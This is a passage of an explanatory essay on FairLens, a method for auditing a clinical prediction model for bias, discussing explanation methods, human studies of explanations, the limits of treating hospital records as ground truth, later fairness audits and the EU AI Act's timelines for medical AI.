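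CAML's attention mechanism gives each stretch of ten words a weight for each code. The researchers added up these weights for each word and looked for the words that mattered most in the wrong predictions. Two that stood out were "chf", an abbreviation for congestive heart failure, and "lasix", a drug for the fluid build-up it causes. When the researchers read the notes, they found that "chf" often referred to a past episode or to the patient's family, context that CAML had missed.

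This explanation is more convincing than the heart valve rules because anyone can compare it with the text. However, the attention weights come from inside the model, so the audit doesn't show that FairLens could do the same for a closed commercial product. Attention weights are also never negative, so they can't identify words that made the model less likely to assign a code, which would be a serious limitation when explaining why the model missed one.

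### Two objections to explaining black boxes

Doctor XAI creates its variants at random, so two runs on the same patient can produce different rules. Panigutti calls this instability an open problem. She suggests running the method several times and merging the results, though this would take much longer. GlocalX doesn't solve the problem, because it merges rules from different patients rather than rules from repeated runs on one patient. The FairLens paper doesn't report whether the atrial fibrillation rule appeared in a second run.

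The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin raised a more fundamental objection in 2019, arguing that researchers should stop explaining black boxes for high-stakes decisions and use models that people can understand directly. As Panigutti summarises her argument, developers often choose black boxes because they wrongly believe them to be more accurate, and an added explanation forces users to rely on two models instead of one.

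Panigutti calls the criticism valid but defends explanations as a way to debug models and to check complex ones that have no equally good interpretable alternative. Her strongest reply is that if a company won't reveal how its product works, an auditor can't replace it with a transparent model and can only explain it from outside.

That is a good reason to try, but it doesn't make the explanations accurate. The reason also applies best to a hospital that already depends on the product. The hospital in the FairLens scenario hasn't bought anything yet, so it can still look for an interpretable model, as Rudin recommends.

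### Do explanations help people find bias?

Even an accurate explanation may not help the person who reads it. Panigutti tested Doctor XAI on 28 healthcare workers, including 20 nurses and five doctors. They read a patient's history and estimated the chance of a heart attack in the near future, then saw Doctor AI's prediction and could revise their estimate. Each participant did this once with an explanation and once without, for two similar patients. The outcome was the weight of advice:

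$$\text{WOA} = \frac{|F - I|}{|A - I|}$$

$I$ is the initial estimate, $F$ is the final estimate, and $A$ is the model's advice, which was always 100%. Someone who moved from 40% to 60% would score 20/60, or 0.33.

The median was 0 without an explanation and 0.31 with one (p = 0.002). Yet participants didn't report more trust in the system that gave explanations, and most were dissatisfied with the explanation. One doctor found it made the decision "lengthy and arduous". Panigutti suspects automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, because people followed explanations they didn't think were good. The study can't confirm this, since it used only patients for whom the model was right, so moving towards its advice was always an improvement. The participants were also people who treat patients, whereas an auditor's job is to notice when the model is wrong.

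*"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, 2026) tested 83 people on a model that predicted that Black men would fail the bar exam and everyone else would pass. Participants saw eight candidates with varying amounts of accurate but unhelpful information, such as the model's overall accuracy and profiles of similar candidates. Those who saw the most information agreed with the model 83% of the time, compared with 70% for the others. In the group that saw the least, 43% raised problems with race or gender, more than in either other group. Nobody fully worked out what the model was doing. The researchers had deliberately withheld the information that would have exposed it, so the study didn't test rules like Doctor XAI's, which name the inputs that matter. But an eleven-part rule could overwhelm an auditor in much the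 same way.

More direct information about bias might work better. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), Daish, Dix and colleagues had 48 non-experts make parole decisions alone, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias, which the researchers had simulated. On average, a participant's accuracy differed between Black and white candidates by 27 percentage points alone, 17 with the AI and 11 with the chart. But participants made 8, 16 and 32 decisions respectively, and small samples produce large gaps by chance. An unbiased person who is right 60% of the time would have average gaps of about 27, 19 and 14 points. The researchers report that they found no significant effect of the unequal numbers in a simulation, but their results look very much like chance.

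*Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025), a study of hate-speech detection, has more encouraging results. It measured how heavily explanations relied on words for sensitive groups, and found that the best methods were good at identifying biased predictions. A small human study also suggested that these signals can help people audit for fairness. But Doctor AI's inputs don't state a patient's ethnicity or insurance, so an auditor would have to look for codes that stand in for them, which is much harder.

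The ranking half of FairLens may be easier to use than its explanations. Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, gave 70 recruitment staff and job seekers a dashboard of fairness scores for a job-matching system. Most correctly identified the most disadvantaged group, and those who spent longer on the task did better. But after using the dashboard, the participants' median score on a test of how it worked was only 43%, and how well they thought they understood it didn't match their scores.

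## What an outside audit can and cannot establish

Panigutti and colleagues built FairLens because they think hospitals shouldn't have to rely on a vendor's own checks. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A vendor's internal audit weighs costs against benefits, and the pursuit of profit may skew it.
2. The patients whose data trained the product may differ from the hospital's patients.
3. The hospital can query the product at will and has years of its own records.
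4. So the hospital can test the product independently before anyone uses it on a patient.

The worry about profit is plausible, although Panigutti and colleagues give no example of a vendor hiding a bias. A company has an obvious reason to report the groups and measures on which its product looks good. But a hospital that expects the software to save money may not want to find a problem either, and FairLens doesn't require the hospital to publish its findings. Panigutti and colleagues also consider internal audits essential, and suggest that developers could run FairLens before release with help from people who know medicine.

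A better reason for a local test is that a hospital's patients may differ from the model's original patients. Doctor AI's original patients were very different from Boston's, and a vendor can't easily check whether such a difference matters without the hospital's records. For the same reason, a good result in Boston is weak evidence about any other hospital. The result also goes out of date when the vendor updates the model or the hospital's patients change, so FairLens recommends that hospitals keep monitoring a product after they adopt it.

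FairLens's only technical requirement is that the auditor can query the model at will, but that is a lot to ask of a vendor. The main audit needed predictions for about 24,000 visits, and Doctor XAI then ran the model on many altered histories. This could be expensive if the vendor charges per prediction. Software licences also often forbid reverse engineering, and a vendor might argue that this includes training a decision tree to imitate its product. The FairLens paper doesn't discuss contracts, but a hospital should ask for the right to test before it signs one, when it has the most leverage.

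Hospitals may have more usable data than the main audit suggests. A hospital buying a finished product could audit it on all its records, not just the fifth used in the paper. A hospital the size of the Boston one would then have around 1,430 visits by Asian patients over 65, compared with 286 in the paper. A hospital a tenth of that size, with the same mix of patients, would have around 143. The records must also suit the product. American hospitals switched from ICD-9 to ICD-10 in October 2015, so an audit on ICD-9 records today would test the product on patients from over a decade ago.

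Staff who understand both statistics and medicine are probably harder to find, and many American hospitals already leave much of their predictive AI unchecked for bias.

Even a hospital with all of these can only learn how the model's predictions compare with past records. No clinician has acted on the predictions yet, so the audit can't show whether patients would get better or worse care.

### Limits the authors accept

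FairLens can't identify where a bias comes from. The source could be the training data, the learning algorithm or the prediction task itself, and the remedies differ. Adding data from older patients might help if the vendor trained on too few of them, but it wouldn't help if the product predicts the wrong thing.

FairLens also leaves the auditor to judge whether a difference between groups is justified, and provides no standard for doing so. Two hospitals could therefore read the same report and come to opposite conclusions.

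A third concern is misuse. If a hospital linked FairLens's results to the doctors responsible for each patient, it could look for doctors who treat some groups differently. Panigutti and colleagues think assessing doctors is valuable, but they didn't intend FairLens for it and warn that this use needs proper consideration.

A disparity score for one doctor's patients would need to be interpreted with caution. It would measure how far that doctor's diagnoses differ from the predictions of a model trained on what other doctors usually record. A doctor who spotted valve disease that colleagues tend to miss would therefore get a worse score. Most doctors would also have too few patients in any one group for the score to be reliable.

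### When the records are wrong

The most serious objection to FairLens is that it treats the hospital's records as the truth. Suppose that 20 of 100 patients in a group have valve disease. The doctors may have recorded all 20 cases or only half of them, and so may the model:

| Cases recorded | Cases predicted | What FairLens reports | What is really happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | No error | The model and the doctors are right |
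| 20 | 10 | Under-prediction | The model misses half the cases |
| 10 | 20 | Over-prediction | The doctors miss half the cases |
| 10 | 10 | No error | Both miss the same cases |

If the doctors missed half the cases, FairLens would prefer a model that repeats their mistake to one that finds every patient.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm predicted how much a patient would cost, as a stand-in for how much care the patient needed. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, the algorithm rated the Black patients as lower risks. Correcting the bias would have raised the percentage of Black patients receiving extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%, according to the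 account in *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* (Alu, Oluwadare et al., 2026).

If a hospital had audited that algorithm as FairLens does, with recorded costs as the ground truth, it would have found little wrong, because Black and white patients with the same score went on to have about the same costs. Obermeyer and colleagues discovered the bias by comparing the scores with the number of chronic illnesses each patient had. They were outsiders too, so an outside audit can find this kind of bias if it has a second measure of health.

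Diagnosis codes reflect health more directly than costs do, so the problem is probably smaller for Doctor AI. But patients get a code only if they reach a doctor and the doctor recognises the disease, and both may be less likely for some groups.

As a partial answer, Panigutti and colleagues suggest that if the model's predictions for a group disagree with the hospital's records, the hospital should investigate how it treated those patients, since the fault may lie there. This works if the vendor trained its model on data from somewhere with better diagnosis, because the model would then predict valve disease that the hospital's doctors tend to miss, and the score would rise.

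If the doctors behind the training data missed the same disease in the same kind of patient, the score would stay low and nobody would investigate. That could easily happen when the cause is a widespread problem such as poor access to specialists. It is especially likely in the FairLens experiment, where the training and auditing records came from the same hospital.

An auditor could look for signs of disease that don't depend on a doctor's diagnosis. In MIMIC-IV, for example, an auditor could count patients whose blood tests suggest kidney disease but who have no diagnosis code for it. However, doctors choose whom to test, and the measurements can mislead. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness*, give the example of MELD, a score used in liver transplantation. MELD relies on creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function. Women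 typically have less creatinine than men, so the score underestimates their kidney problems and lowers their chances of a transplant.

In *A pipeline for enabling path-specific causal fairness in observational health data* (2026), Kashyap, Matijevic and colleagues argue that comparing a model's performance between groups can't show how bias in the model compares with bias in the data. They instead estimate how much race or gender affects the recorded outcomes, both directly and through the rest of the medical record, and do the same for the model's predictions. If the effect is stronger in the predictions, the model has probably made a bias worse.

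The method needs assumptions about what causes what. In tests on synthetic data, its estimates had large errors with 500 or more features, so the researchers looked for ways to reduce the number of features. The FairLens data has 8,259 different ICD-9 codes. The method still can't recover a diagnosis that no doctor made.

### Later audits

Liu and colleagues reviewed 467 studies of fairness in clinical AI available up to September 2024. Only 41 used explanation methods, and 32 of those did so to explore how bias arises, as FairLens does. FairLens shares some of the field's common weaknesses. All 467 studies used past data, 66% used only public datasets, and only 33 studies involved clinicians.

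No hospital is known to have used FairLens to vet a real product. *Towards Transparent Healthcare* (Metta, Beretta and colleagues, 2024) describes the method at length but mentions no such case. The review came out of the same European research project that helped fund FairLens, so its authors would probably have known of one. They call FairLens invaluable for healthcare professionals but cite no evidence of professionals using it.

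FairLens leaves open whether explanations are worse for some groups. Alan Perotti, who co-wrote FairLens, later worked on this question with Bel Bordes. In *Auditing Fairness and Explainability in Chest X-Ray Image Classifiers* (2024), they retrained a known image classifier on three public collections of chest X-rays, then tested four methods that produce heatmaps of the areas that mattered most to a prediction.

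The test compared heatmaps with hand-drawn boxes around the disease, which were available for 984 images. It used the 574 cases in which the model had correctly found a disease. On a scale where 1 is perfect overlap, GradCAM, a popular heatmap method, scored 0.564 for enlarged hearts but only 0.022 for nodules. The heatmaps were about equally accurate across patient groups, but with so few images the test could easily have missed a difference. It also covered only correct predictions, whereas FairLens explains errors.

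Most X-rays have no such boxes, so Bel Bordes and Perotti tried two substitutes. One blacks out an image step by step, starting with the areas the heatmap ranks as most important, and tracks how fast the model's prediction changes. In an example they show, blacking out random areas had much the same effect. They rejected both substitutes and concluded that measuring disparity in explanations first requires a way to measure their quality.

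FairLens has the same difficulty, because nobody knows the true reason Doctor AI missed a valve disorder. An auditor could at least compare how well Doctor XAI's decision trees imitate Doctor AI in each group, but the FairLens paper doesn't report this comparison.

Alu and colleagues simulated 1,000 patients so that the true risks would be known. They generated each patient's chance of returning to hospital within 30 days from age, weight, other illnesses and gender, with a lower chance for men than for equally sick women. They trained two models on this data and compared the share of actual readmissions that each model predicted for men and for women. The gap was 25.6 percentage points for logistic regression, which is easy to interpret, and 5.5 points for a random forest, a type of model that is hard to interpret. Only the larger gap was statistically significant. A hospital that follows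 Rudin's advice and buys an interpretable model would therefore still need to audit it.

When the researchers made the planted bias eight times stronger, the gap rose only from 15.8 to 29.8 points, so an auditor couldn't tell from the gap how strong the underlying bias was. The simulated men really did return less often. The researchers could call this a bias because they had planted it, but an auditor with real records would have to work out whether men were healthier or just less likely to come back.

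Alu and colleagues argue that outside audits often miss the root cause of a bias because the model's workings are hidden. They want developers to keep a log of where the data came from, how the model changed and how it reached each decision. Such a log could help trace a bias to its source, which FairLens cannot do, but it requires the vendor's cooperation, which FairLens does not. Stan, Stiglic and Juarez (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, describe the simulation as a methodological demonstration that still needs testing in real clinics.

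Audits of language models can test for bias more directly by changing only the patient's stated demographics. In *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (2025), Omar, Soffer and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, half real and half synthetic. Each case had 32 versions, one with no demographic label and 31 with different ones. The models recommended advanced scans such as CT and MRI more often for patients labelled as high-income. For some LGBTQIA+ labels, they recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often as doctors considered necessary.

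An auditor can test a model by changing details such as a patient's ethnicity or insurance while keeping the symptoms the same. FairLens doesn't do this, and it would be pointless with Doctor AI, which never receives those details. When a model does receive them, the test partly avoids the problem of biased records. The auditor can see whether the model recommends a scan for a rich patient but not for a poor one with the same symptoms, without knowing what past doctors did. The test can't find a bias that works through the medical history, as any bias in Doctor AI would.

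### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act treats AI in medical devices as high-risk if the device needs a conformity assessment by an outside body. Article 10 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that could affect health and safety or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. Article 14 requires providers to design each system so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes being able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias and override its output.

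As of December 2026, these duties don't yet apply to medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), signed on 8 July, postponed them to 2 August 2028, partly because technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, only one of those standards, on quality management, has appeared. The European Commission has until August 2027 to specify which requirements it will relax where medical device law already gives equal protection.

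Products already on the market in August 2028 will be exempt until their makers significantly change the design. The exemption also covers new copies of the same model, so in 2029 a hospital could buy a product whose maker never had to meet the Act's rules on bias. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include those sold to some public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030.

In *The role of explainable AI in the context of the AI Act* (2023), Panigutti and others concluded that the draft Act neither required explainable AI nor banned black boxes, and relied instead on transparency, documentation and human oversight. If the same is true of the final Act, a vendor could comply with it and still sell hospitals a product whose inner workings they can't inspect.

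Since July 2026, the European Union Act has allowed hospitals to process sensitive data such as ethnicity to look for bias in high-risk systems, but it explicitly doesn't require them to. A hospital may do so only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't work. It must keep the sensitive data from other parties and delete it afterwards. The restriction on sharing could complicate an audit through a vendor's online interface, because patients' diagnosis codes are sensitive data too.
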